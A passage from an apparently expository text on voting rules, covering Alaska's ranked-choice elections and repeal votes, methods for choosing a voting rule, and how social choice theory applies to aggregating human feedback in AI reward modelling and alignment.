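- *Monotonicity.* Suppose 5,164 of the voters who ranked only Palin had put Peltola first instead. Palin would again have gone out, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 84,615. Peltola would have lost because she gained votes.

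*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* calls such a set of ballots exceptionally rare for a real election. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, estimates that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR, but that Peltola would probably have won under approval voting too.

Leading Republicans complained about the election, but not in these terms. Reason reports that Palin called IRV "voter suppression", and that Senator Tom Cotton called it "a scam to rig elections" because 60 per cent of voters had chosen a Republican and a Democrat had won. Cotton treated the two Republicans, Palin and Begich, as interchangeable, but only half of Begich's voters ranked Palin second, and 29 per cent ranked Peltola second. A better argument would have been that a majority preferred Begich to the winner, Peltola.

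The old system would not have corrected this failure on the same ballots. Peltola had the most first-place votes, so she also wins under plurality. Party primaries would have let only one Republican reach the general election. If the voters who ranked a Republican first had decided that primary, Palin would have won it by 58,973 to 53,810 and then lost to Peltola. Different rules might have changed the campaigns and who voted, so this shows only that the failure gave no clear reason to prefer the old system.

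### Two attempts at repeal in Alaska

Palin lost to Peltola again in November 2022, and days later she was the first to sign a petition for repeal. Alaskans have now voted on the system three times:

| Year | Share supporting the system (%) | Campaign money |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50.6 | – |
| 2024 | 50.1 | nearly $14 million for keeping it, about 100 times what the other side spent |
| 2026 | 53.8 | $10.4 million for keeping it, nearly $2.6 million for repeal |

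The 2024 recount found 160,973 votes against repeal and 160,230 for it, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom announces completion of Ballot Measure 2 recount* (2024). Alaska Public Media's *Alaska's ranked choice repeal measure fails by 664 votes* (2024), which gives the margin before the recount, is the source for the 2024 spending figures. KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026) is the source for the 2026 spending figures. The certified share for 2026 was 53.82 per cent, according to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race*.

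Money probably helped the system survive in 2024, when a few hundred votes would have reversed the result. It doesn't explain why support rose in 2026, since the spending advantage had fallen from about 100 to one to about four to one. The makeup of the electorate may be one reason for the rise. In HeadTopics' *'A large and growing mandate'*, Bethany Marcum, who ran the 2026 repeal campaign, blamed its defeat on money and a more moderate midterm electorate, and thought repeal would have passed in 2028. Scott Kendall, who helped write the 2020 measure, agreed that midterm voters are slightly less partisan.

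The 2026 campaign coincided with a dispute over Senator Dan Sullivan's race, in which a second Dan Sullivan was on the ballot. Opponents of the system alleged that Democrats had recruited him to draw votes from the senator, which Democrats denied, according to WXXI News' *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026). A namesake is especially harmful to a candidate under plurality, because the candidate loses every vote cast for the namesake by mistake. Under IRV, voters could rank both Sullivans and leave out Peltola, the Democratic candidate.

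The namesake did not change the result. Peltola had 144,486 first choices to the senator's 131,965 (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). Her total was just over half of the vote, so the count never went to a second round. Huang (2026), in *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, used the ballot records to work out what would have happened if it had. Of the ballots that ranked the namesake first, 34 per cent would have ended up counting for Peltola and 23 per cent for the senator. Huang works for FairVote, but outsiders can check the calculation because the state publishes the records.

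The size of the margin also helped end the dispute. The US Justice Department had sued over the election, but it asked an appeals court to dismiss the case because the lawsuit depended on a closer result, according to KYUK's *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (2026). Peltola's lead was more than two and a half times the namesake's vote. If she had led by only a few hundred votes, the same rule and ballots could have led to a much longer fight over whether she had won.

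### Adoptions and bans elsewhere

Most other American states that voted on ranked ballots in 2024 rejected them. Early counts in Reason's *Ranked Choice Voting Initiatives Massively Fail* (2024) showed 55 per cent voting against in Colorado, 69 per cent in Idaho and 54 per cent in Nevada, where voters had approved a similar measure two years earlier. Reformers had spent more than $100 million nationally, according to ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US*. The same article reports some successes for ranked voting, which Washington, D.C., and Oak Park, Illinois, adopted and Bloomington, Minnesota, chose to keep.

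Missouri voters banned ranked voting in the same election. Florida and Tennessee had banned it in 2022, and by the end of 2025 more than a dozen states had done so. Most of these states had never used it in a statewide election, so they can't have banned it because it failed in their own statewide elections.

Approval voting has also faced state bans. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it in 2018 with over 60 per cent of the vote and used it in several city elections, but in 2025 the state banned both approval and ranked voting. St. Louis adopted it in 2020 for the first round of city elections, from which the top two candidates advance to a second. Missouri also has a ban, but it exempts the city's existing system.

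Britain held a national referendum on IRV, known there as the alternative vote, in May 2011. About 68 per cent voted against it, on a turnout of 42 per cent. The Liberal Democrats, who expected to gain seats, campaigned for the change, their Conservative coalition partners campaigned against it, and Labour was divided. Opponents claimed it would cost £250 million, a figure that included the referendum itself and counting machines the government had not proposed to buy.

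Parties have less at stake in professional societies. The Mathematical Association of America and IEEE, an engineers' association, both adopted approval voting in the 1980s. IEEE dropped it in 2002 because, its executive director said, few members were using it. When every voter approves only one candidate, approval voting works exactly like plurality, so members may give it up without objecting to its results. Debian, a volunteer project that develops a free operating system, adopted Schulze's Condorcet rule in 2003. This shows that people can accept a complicated count, at least in a group with many programmers who can check it themselves.

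### Why voters turn against a rule

A Condorcet failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for voters to reject a rule. Burlington repealed IRV after such a failure, but Alaska had the same failure and has kept IRV twice. Idaho and Colorado rejected IRV without having had a failure in a statewide election. A failure may still contribute to rejection, because opponents can point to a majority who preferred another candidate to the winner.

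There is better evidence for partisan interest. The Alaska Republican Party opposed the system after its candidates lost in 2022. *Alaskans Keep Their Model Election System* (Lee, 2024), published by the pro-reform Sightline Institute, reports that several Republicans who had benefited from the system, including Senator Lisa Murkowski, supported it publicly. But self-interest can't explain every case. Governor Mike Dunleavy won under both the old and new systems and still favoured repeal, which he called a matter of "trust, clarity, and confidence", according to Must Read Alaska's *Lieutenant Governor Approves Petition to Repeal Ranked-Choice Voting*. In 2024, about 55 per cent of Alaska's voters chose Donald Trump, but only 49.9 per cent of votes on the repeal measure were in favour, so some of his supporters must have voted to keep the system or skipped the question.

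In a 2024 survey cited by Huang, 84 per cent of Alaska voters called IRV simple. Opponents often say it is confusing, and President Trump is among them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026). But 49.9 per cent of those who voted on repeal in 2024 wanted to end IRV. If the survey sample was representative of them all, at least a third found IRV simple and still voted to repeal it, since 84 and 49.9 per cent add up to about 34 more than 100. Some opponents may have been confused, but many must have had other reasons.

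One of those reasons may have had nothing to do with IRV, since the Alaskan measures also covered the open primary and donation disclosure. In 2026, supporters of repeal complained that a candidate for governor had withdrawn after finishing second in the primary and that long-shot candidates had reached the general election, which are mostly complaints about the primary. Someone who liked IRV but wanted party primaries back could not vote for that combination.

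The timing of Alaska's two repeal votes gives a little evidence on whether people judge the voting rule or its results. Alaskans voted on repeal before they knew who had won that day, so they could react only to earlier winners. The 2024 vote came after Peltola's victories, and the 2026 vote came after Begich had defeated her under the same system in 2024. Support for the system was higher the second time, as we would expect if some Republicans had objected mainly to losing. But the electorate and the campaigns had changed too, and the totals don't show whether any individual voters changed their minds.

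These places are also not a random sample, so we should be careful about generalising from them. Reformers choose where to propose a new rule, and opponents are more likely to attempt repeal where adoption was close or a prominent candidate has just lost. Places where a new rule works without controversy get much less attention. Plurality's failures also get much less attention, because its ballots don't reveal them.

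## Deciding who chooses the rule, and how

Burlington and Alaska put their voting rules to a referendum, but a referendum is itself a vote, so someone had already decided how to count it. That causes little trouble with two rules on the ballot, because majority rule is the obvious method. An organisation that wants to compare plurality, Borda and IRV first needs a rule for three options, and perhaps another rule to choose that one. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) recounts that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this regress in 1962 but mostly avoided it by focusing on decisions that have everyone's consent.

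### A poll of voting theorists

A group could leave the choice to people who study voting rules. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports a 2010 poll in which 22 such specialists chose from 18 rules for electing a mayor. Approval voting came first with 15 approvals, followed by IRV with 10 and Copeland with 9, with Kemeny just behind. Maximin got 5, Borda 4 and plurality none.

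The participants improvised the procedure. William Zwicker suggested using approval voting and was surprised that nobody objected. They had little time to think. Some pictured a large electorate, while others pictured a city council choosing the mayor. Zwicker admitted that he approved many rules partly because that was the best way to make plurality look bad.

About half of the voters later explained their votes. Nicholas Miller liked approval voting best because it is easy to explain and count, and newspapers can print the totals. Felsenthal approved only Kemeny and Copeland, and ranked approval voting 16th, two places below plurality. Moshé Machover thought majority rule should govern the choice of a procedure, so he approved only Condorcet rules. Tideman was startled by the support for approval voting. He thought approval ballots were a reasonable way to learn which rules had general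 support, but wanted voters to rank the rules when deciding which was best.

The ballots support his view. Seven people approved both approval voting and IRV, and four approved neither. Only the other 11 ballots show a preference between the two, and they favour approval voting by eight to three. If the 11 people who approved both or neither all preferred IRV, it would win head to head by 14 to 8. At least one of them did, since Vincent Merlin approved both but put IRV slightly higher. The poll is therefore better evidence that specialists found approval voting acceptable than that they thought it the best rule. Laslier suggested repeating the poll now that the result is known, but nobody seems to have published a second one.

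### Asking a rule to choose itself

Members of an organisation may reasonably want to choose the voting rule themselves, but they often favour a candidate. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which voters preferred the rules that helped their candidate.

Suppose the 100 voters in the running example care only about who wins. Plurality elects A, Borda elects B and IRV elects C, so the 40 ABC voters rank the rules plurality, Borda, IRV. The 25 BCA voters rank them Borda, IRV, plurality, and the 35 CBA voters rank them IRV, Borda, plurality. The ballots on the rules therefore match the ballots on the options, with each rule in place of the option it elects. Plurality selects itself with 40 first places, Borda selects itself with 125 points, and IRV selects itself by 60 to 40. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006)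 gives a similar case with 19 voters, in which Borda, plurality, a runoff and any Condorcet rule elect four different options and all select themselves.

The answer also depends on which rules the group considers. If the only options are plurality and Borda, 60 voters prefer Borda's winner, so a plurality vote selects Borda. A Borda vote can also reject Borda. With the earlier profile of three ABC and two BCA ballots, Borda elects B and plurality elects A, so a Borda vote between the two rules selects plurality by three to two.

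A stricter test requires a rule to select itself on every profile and against every finite list of rivals, with ties between rules that elect the same option broken in its favour. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that only a dictatorship passes, among neutral rules that always elect an option everyone ranks first. The main step in Koray and Slinko's version of the proof is short:

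1. Suppose the rule elects X. Choose any shorter list of options that includes X.
2. For each other option on the shorter list, find a rival rule that elects it. Voters rank these rules, together with the original one, exactly as they rank the options on the shorter list.
3. If the original rule selects itself, then by neutrality it must also elect X from the shorter list.

Removing losing options therefore cannot change the winner. This is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and an argument like Arrow's then rules out everything except dictatorship. A dictatorship passes the test because no rival rule can produce an outcome the dictator prefers to her favourite.

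If voters judge rules by the options they elect, no rival can beat a Condorcet rule in a majority vote when there is a Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers that winner to any other option. When a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, some option beats the rule's winner head to head, so a majority prefers a rival rule that elects that option.

Step 2 arguably allows rivals that nobody would consider adopting, so Koray and Slinko tried admitting only rules that satisfy Pareto. With three or more voters, this lets only one more kind of rule pass, which elects whichever Pareto-efficient option a designated voter likes least. If that voter were one of the ABC voters in the running example, C would win. Every rule a group might plausibly adopt fails the strict test, so failing it is no reason to reject a rule.

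### Rules that survive their own amendments

Barbera and Jackson set a weaker requirement, that too few people want to replace the rule for a replacement to pass. In their model, a group votes on changes to the status quo, and a change passes if at least *s* people support it. Members choose this quota before they know which side they will be on, but each knows how likely she is to want change. A quota *s* is *self-stable* if, for every other quota, fewer than *s* members prefer that quota to *s*.

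In a group of ten, four conservatives each have a 1 per cent chance of wanting a change, and six reformers each have a 99 per cent chance. The reformers prefer a quota of 4 votes. If exactly four people support a change, they are probably all reformers, so each reformer has about a two-thirds chance of being one of them. If only three support it, her chance is slightly below half, so a quota of 3 is too low for her. By the same reasoning, the conservatives prefer a quota of 8.

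Majority rule, with a quota of 6, doesn't last because the six reformers have enough votes to lower the quota to 4. A quota of 4 doesn't last either, because the four conservatives can raise it. Only 7 and 8 are self-stable. In another of Barbera and Jackson's examples, no quota is self-stable. Three of the five members like a quota of 2 best, one likes 3 and one likes 4. If the quota is 2, the other two members raise it to 3, and the first three then lower it back to 2.

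The remedy is a separate quota for amendments. Majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity, since any change would make at least one member worse off. A two-thirds requirement for amendments may not be enough. With 11 reformers and five conservatives, an ordinary decision needs nine votes under majority rule and an amendment needs 11, so the reformers can lower the ordinary quota to six, which they prefer.

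A lenient rule for amendments can also undermine a strict rule for ordinary decisions. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote for local school bonds, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. They lowered it to 55 per cent with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would have met neither the old threshold nor the new one.

A supermajority requirement protects bad rules as well as good ones. In the running example, 60 voters prefer Borda's winner to plurality's and 65 prefer it to IRV's. If replacing a rule takes 67 votes, the group will keep whichever of the three rules it starts with, even plurality, which elects the option that 60 voters rank last.

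### Choosing before anyone knows who will gain

People should find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will help. Barbera and Jackson's model supports this for votes between two options. In the model, everyone likes majority rule best if all are equally likely to want change, even if that likelihood is only 1 per cent. The reason is much the same as in the Rae–Taylor theorem.

In the group of ten, members who didn't yet know whether they would be reformers or conservatives would all be content with majority rule. But once they found out, the six reformers would lower the quota to four. The group can prevent this by also agreeing at the start that an amendment needs seven votes, which neither side has. Early agreement and a supermajority requirement work better together here than either does alone.

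Agreeing on a rule is harder when there are three or more options. The theorists in Normandy had no mayoral candidate to protect, but they still disagreed about whether a Condorcet winner should always win and how much the strength of voters' preferences should count. Not knowing one's interests therefore removes only one source of disagreement. A real group can't forget its interests, but it can delay a new rule for several elections, which makes members less sure who will benefit.

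### Voting on axioms

Members who can't agree on a rule may still agree on some principles. *Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein 2022; Schmidtlein and Endriss 2023) proposes that a group rank sets of axioms by how much it cares about them. For each profile, the method goes down the list until it finds a set that allows only one outcome, which wins.

Suppose a group puts the Condorcet winner criterion first and Young's four axioms for Borda second. In the running example, B wins under the first axiom. When majority cycles leave no Condorcet winner, the group applies the second set and elects the Borda winner. This procedure is Black's rule. Its appeal is that every result comes with a reason, and that axioms no single rule can satisfy together can each decide some cases.

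The reasons may be misleading, however. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, describe the *Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, in which a group uses axioms to reach a decision that violates them. In a cycle, a group using Black's rule would cite reinforcement, one of Young's axioms, to justify the Borda winner, although Black's rule is a Condorcet rule and therefore violates reinforcement. Abramowitz and Mattei use the same rule to show how an explanation can deceive. A member who insists on Borda may hear that the group "used Borda" this time, when it would have abandoned Borda if a Condorcet winner had lost the Borda count.

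The paradox doesn't arise for axioms that concern only the ballots and the result, such as "the winner must be Pareto-efficient". For other axioms, the group can avoid deceiving anyone by publishing the whole procedure and admitting which axioms the procedure violates.

Members may disagree about how to rank the axioms, and combining their rankings requires a voting rule. In 2005 Franz Dietrich proposed avoiding this by letting each person name a rule and choosing the outcome that the named rules produce most often. But if each voter in the running example names the rule that elects their favourite, 40 name plurality, 35 IRV and 25 Borda, so A wins, as under plurality.

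### Letting the ballots pick the rule

Berker and colleagues avoid asking anyone which rule they prefer. Their method, *Aggregation by Consistency*, starts from a list of acceptable rules and uses the ballots to choose among them:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each rule to both groups, producing two rankings of the options. Count one point for each pair of options that the two rankings put in opposite order, and half a point for each pair that is tied in either.
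3. Repeat with many random splits, and pick the rule with the lowest average.

The idea is that a good rule should give much the same answer if a similar group voted again. The table applies the method to the running example and to a second profile with the same three ballot types. For IRV, the ranking is in reverse order of elimination. With three options, a split can score at most 3.

| Rule | 40 ABC, 25 BCA, 35 CBA | 45 ABC, 35 BCA, 20 CBA |
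|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Kemeny | 0.1 (elects B) | 0.6 (elects B) |
| Borda | 0.4 (elects B) | 0.4 (elects B) |
| IRV | 0.7 (elects C) | 0.4 (elects B) |
| Plurality | 0.8 (elects A) | 0.3 (elects A) |

In the running example, the method picks Copeland or Kemeny, and B wins. In the second profile, it picks plurality, which elects A, although 55 of the 100 voters rank A last and A loses to each rival by 45 to 55. Plurality is more consistent there because A's lead in first-place votes is safer than the narrow majorities against A. Consistency measures how little a result depends on who happened to vote, so a consistent rule can still produce a poor result.

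Berker and colleagues recognise an extreme form of this problem. A rule that always returns the same ranking, whatever the ballots, would be perfectly consistent, so they consider only rules that satisfy basic axioms such as neutrality. A group could go further and admit only Condorcet rules, which would rule out A in the second profile. Berker and colleagues prove that if every rule on the list satisfies the Condorcet criterion, so does the combined procedure. But someone then has to decide whether to require the Condorcet criterion before the method starts.

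The method has two attractive properties. If it picks plurality for a set of ballots, it picks veto, the rule that elects the option with the fewest last places, when every ballot is reversed. It also picks plurality when the lower places are evenly scrambled, so that only the first places are informative. Any method that picks the rule with the highest total utility lacks the second property.

However, the method can pick the same rule for two separate electorates but a different rule when they merge. It can also violate monotonicity even when every rule on the list satisfies it, because moving an option up some ballots may change which rule the method picks. Berker and colleagues prove that no method that treats voters equally can avoid these failures while keeping the properties in the previous paragraph. In their experiments, both failures were usually rare.

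They also tested whether more consistent rules tend to be more accurate. They generated rankings of 100 items from two statistical models with a known correct order, and under each model the most accurate rule was also the most consistent. In peer reviews of proposals for a large radio telescope, dropping each proposal's best and worst ranks before a Borda count made the results less consistent. This evidence is useful for tasks that have a correct answer or that a different panel could easily have judged. It carries less weight for elections, where voters may want different things.

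In 21 of 25 American elections that had used IRV, at least one rule showed no disagreement between random halves of the voters, though it was not always the same rule. Each election was split only ten times, and consistency is easy to achieve in large electorates. If the running example had 10,000 voters in the same proportions, random halves would almost never disagree under any of the rules in the table. Plurality would reliably elect A, Borda would elect B, and IRV would elect C, so the method would give the group almost no reason to prefer one of them.

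## Choosing the rule behind an AI system's shared behaviour

A company training a language model combines the views of annotators who compare responses, though they may not know they are voting. A reward model learns from their comparisons to give each response a single score, and the company then trains the language model to give responses with high scores. If half of the annotators want the system to refuse a request and half want it to answer, the scores must favour one side or treat both responses as equally good. Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual method treats such disagreement as random error around a judgement that everyone shares.

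Under ideal conditions, standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda scores. If developers first replace the individual choices with the majority's choice for each pair of responses, as many do, they get Copeland's ranking instead. Developers therefore use a voting rule even if they didn't mean to choose one.

### What researchers ask of the rule

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that social choice theory should guide decisions about who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how developers combine and use it.

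The kind of feedback collected limits what any rule can achieve. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a group might prefer the first because it leaves nobody badly off. If each annotator makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that nobody cares much or that two camps strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference.

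Luise Ge and colleagues, also in 2024, applied two axioms to learned rewards. Pareto requires a response to get a higher reward than another if every annotator prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if there is one. In the running example, that ranking is BCA. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues adds robustness to near-copies, discussed earlier, and a limit on how much average utility a method can lose because it uses only comparisons.

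*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies axioms to the finished system. Its example is a chatbot that helps school pupils find university courses. Education authorities, parents' associations and universities each tell the chatbot in ordinary language what they want, and its response is treated as the election winner. No one can prove that such a system always satisfies an axiom, so Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often it does. To test participation, for example, we can run the system with and without one group's instructions and record how often that group is at least as satisfied when it takes part. To test Pareto, we can compare the response with one that ignores all the groups. The response fails the test if every group prefers the one that ignores them.

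A system that ignores everyone's instructions can score well on these measures. Bachmann and colleagues note that ignoring everyone satisfies anonymity, because it treats all groups equally. Such a system would also never violate participation, since no group's instructions would change its response. Testers should therefore also report how often a group's instructions affect the response. They need to repeat each test several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same request even when the instructions haven't changed.

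### How training can break an axiom

An election has a fixed list of options, but a language model can produce unlimited responses, and annotators compare only a few of them. The reward model has to estimate scores for the rest from features that responses share. As a result, a training method can violate axioms that it would satisfy if every response had its own independent score.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a simple example in which three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, and the reward is proportional to that feature. The reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can produce just two of the six possible rankings.

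In the running example, someone asks an AI system whether the death penalty is ever justified. The system refuses to answer under policy A, presents both sides under B, and answers directly under C. If the only feature is how directly the system answers, B lies in the middle and can't get the highest reward, although it is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner. The standard training method makes the reward rise with directness, so the reward ranking is CBA, which violates pairwise majority consistency.

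A restricted reward model can even reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with a single annotator. Here is a version with numbers:

1. Three responses have two features each. X is at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.1, 0.1).
2. The annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. She values X at 0.5, Z at 0.05 and Y at 0, so she prefers Z to Y.
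3. The reward model also has two weights, but their squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve X, and the first feature dominates both.
4. Training therefore sets the weights to about 0.998 and 0.055. Z gets a reward of −0.09, which is lower than Y's reward of 0.

With several annotators, the method can fail without an explicit limit on the weights, because the annotators' disagreements keep the weights small.

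This failure is more likely to matter when there are few voters. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. Three principles will often agree, whereas thousands of annotators rarely do, and it would be hard to defend a reward model that prefers a response that is worse on all three.

Ge and colleagues proved that Pareto can fail for linear rewards, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended this result to more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. These proofs construct cases of failure, so they don't establish how often failure occurs in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that linear rewards satisfy Pareto if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all have the same length. Developers can rescale comparisons to equal length, but real data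 will at best approximate even coverage. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold.

Another approach is to build the axioms into training. Ge and colleagues rank responses in Copeland order wherever a linear reward can reproduce that order without violating Pareto. Their rule satisfies both axioms, but they assume that a linear reward can also reproduce each annotator's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's reward, choosing the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it.

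The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so a new response is scored by the linear part alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for the comparisons it gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on 500 questions, each with four statements that five people had ranked. The linear part reversed 1.39 per cent of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51 per cent under standard training. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44 and 2.24 per cent. But the method was fitted to these same preferences, so the test doesn't measure how well it handles new responses, which is the main purpose of a reward model.

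Even a reward model that satisfies every axiom doesn't guarantee that the system will behave accordingly. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the final probability of a response is:

final probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

A higher β trains the model more strongly towards responses with high rewards. If every response in the running example has its own score, standard training puts B's reward 0.61 above A's and C's 0.20 above A's. If the original model gave all three equally often, B's probability rises to 45 per cent when β is 1 and 98 per cent when β is 10. If the original model instead refused (response A) 90 per cent of the time and gave B and C 5 per cent each, it still refuses 85 per cent of the time when β is 1, although refusal has the lowest reward. Developers therefore need to test the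 responses people will receive as well as the rewards.

### Training without a single score

When majority preferences form a cycle, no reward score can agree with all of them. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example with 35 XYZ, 33 YZX and 32 ZXY ballots, X has a slightly higher Borda score than Y and Z. Strong training towards the highest reward would therefore produce X almost every time, although 65 of the 100 people prefer Z to X.

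*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), avoids this by comparing whole policies. A policy here is the set of probabilities with which a system gives each response. Let P(π beats π′) be the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from π′. Nash learning looks for:

the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

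No rival beats this policy more than half the time. For a single request with a finite list of responses and no penalty for changing the original model, it is the maximal lottery, so it mixes X, Y and Z in the cycle but always gives B in the running example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the policy is still the maximal lottery when some people are indifferent, provided they choose at random. In practice, the model learns by competing against versions of itself. Munos and colleagues used opponents that blend the current model with the original one, and tested the method on summarising text.

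There is also an argument from welfare. Gölz and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), adapt the idea of distortion to this setting. They assume that each response gives a person a utility between 0 and 1, and that she prefers X to Y with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−η × (utility of X − utility of Y)))

When η is high, people reliably choose the response they like more even if the difference is tiny, so their choices reveal little about how strongly they feel. Distortion here is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility to the chosen policy's average utility. For large η, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per person can do better. Reward learning without a penalty has a distortion of at least about η and at most proportional to η².

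The gap becomes exponential when developers penalise departures from the original model, as they usually do. Nash learning still keeps its guarantee relative to policies that depart no further from the original. *Distortion of AI Alignment* also finds that the distortion of reward learning has no upper limit if developers don't draw the comparison pairs independently from one distribution.

This is a good argument for Nash learning where developers can't control which comparisons they collect. But it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that people would be more satisfied with a typical system trained this way.

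### Three policies for one contested request

Suppose the 100 voters rank the three death penalty policies as in the running example. Borda, maximin and the maximal lottery all choose B, so the system presents both sides. IRV chooses C, so the system answers directly. If the group were settling only this request, it could note that three of the four rules agree and that nobody ranks B last. The choice of rule matters more if the group will apply it to many other requests.

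The table rates each rule from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) on six criteria. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Rule | Severity of failures | Frequency of failures | Strategy | Clones | Auditability | Acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| IRV | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Maximin | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
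| Maximal lottery | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

IRV rates worst on severity because in this case it fails to choose the Condorcet winner and gives people who want a refusal a worse result if they vote than if they abstain. Borda rates worst on frequency because it missed Condorcet winners more often than IRV in Plassmann and Tideman's fitted model. The other two rules always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one.

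The strategy ratings for Borda, IRV and maximin follow the German surveys, where IRV was the hardest of the three to manipulate and Borda the easiest. The maximal lottery's rating is less certain. If all 35 people whose true ranking is CBA rank B last, the lottery gives A a 30 per cent chance, B 20 and C 50. On a scale where A is worth 0 to them and C is worth 1, they gain if B is worth less than 0.625. If only 11 of them do it, the tactic backfires and A, their last choice, gets a 58 per cent chance.

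*Clones.* Of the four rules, only IRV and the maximal lottery are immune to exact copies, and Borda is the most exposed.

*Auditability.* Anyone can check Borda and maximin from the published head-to-head totals. IRV needs complete rankings, which ordinary comparison data don't contain. It would also work poorly with thousands of responses, because most would have no first places. It is practical here only because the group is choosing among three described policies. Auditing the lottery also requires sampling many responses to check that each occurs with the right probability.

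For all four rules, the record of the vote shows only what the system is supposed to do. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest using axioms as a vocabulary for auditing trained systems, but warn that a system may violate axioms built into its training as soft constraints without anyone noticing.

The ratings for acceptance rest on the weakest evidence, because it comes from elections and experiments that had nothing to do with AI. Borda gets the highest rating because it favoured compromises in those experiments. The lottery gets the lowest because the system may answer one person and refuse another who asks the same question, which is hard to explain to the person refused.

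Maximin has the highest total if all six criteria count equally, but other weights produce other winners:

| Weights | Borda | IRV | Maximin | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 11 | 12 | **15** | 13 |
| Strategy and clones count three times | 15 | **24** | 23 | 23 |
| Clones count four times | 14 | 21 | 21 | **22** |
| Auditability and acceptance count six times | **41** | 27 | 40 | 23 |

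The second row might suit a public website where organised groups can propose policies and recruit voters. The third might suit a process in which language models write the options. A company that invites a random sample of people and sets the list of policies itself has less reason to worry about either problem.

Changing one rating by a point could reverse the result in any of the last three rows, so the table doesn't prove that any rule is best. Still, maximin is never more than one point behind the winner. A Condorcet rule that satisfies clone independence, such as ranked pairs, would lead in the second and third rows too if it matched maximin on the other criteria. Aggregation by Consistency would not need the weights, but someone would still have to decide which rules to put on its list.

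### One behaviour or several

Choosing B gives only 25 of the 100 people their first choice. If each person could choose a policy for her own conversations, all 100 would get theirs. A city can have only one mayor, but a language model can behave differently with different users, so a group should first ask whether it needs a shared behaviour.

Halpern and colleagues describe several alternatives. Developers can train separate reward models for different groups of people, or a small set of models whose combined choices match those of the whole population. The system can then show several responses, look for a statement that most people accept, follow the user's stated preference, or pick one of the models at random.

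If the system picks a policy at random in proportion to its first-place support, it refuses 40 per cent of the time, presents both sides 25 per cent of the time and answers directly 35 per cent of the time. On average, a person gets her first choice in 34.5 per cent of conversations and her last choice in 38 per cent. If the system always presents both sides (B), nobody gets her last choice. Random selection may be useful in creative work, where people benefit from varied suggestions, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement about when to refuse.

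Letting users choose avoids this problem, but it has two limits. First, some responses affect other people. If someone asks for help with a weapon, the people who might get hurt have a stronger claim to be heard than the user. Second, a personalised system may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want to limit how far it can adapt.

It would be sensible to vote on the limits that apply to everyone and on the default, and to let users choose within those limits. The default still matters because many people may never change it. B is a good default here because all 100 people rank it first or second. If some requests need a shared rule and the same minority keeps losing, the methods for repeated decisions described earlier offer that minority some protection.

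### What companies have done with public input

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) was an early attempt to put public views into a language model. Saffron Huang and colleagues collected preferences through Polis, an online platform for group discussion, turned them into a written set of principles called a constitution, and used it to train a model.

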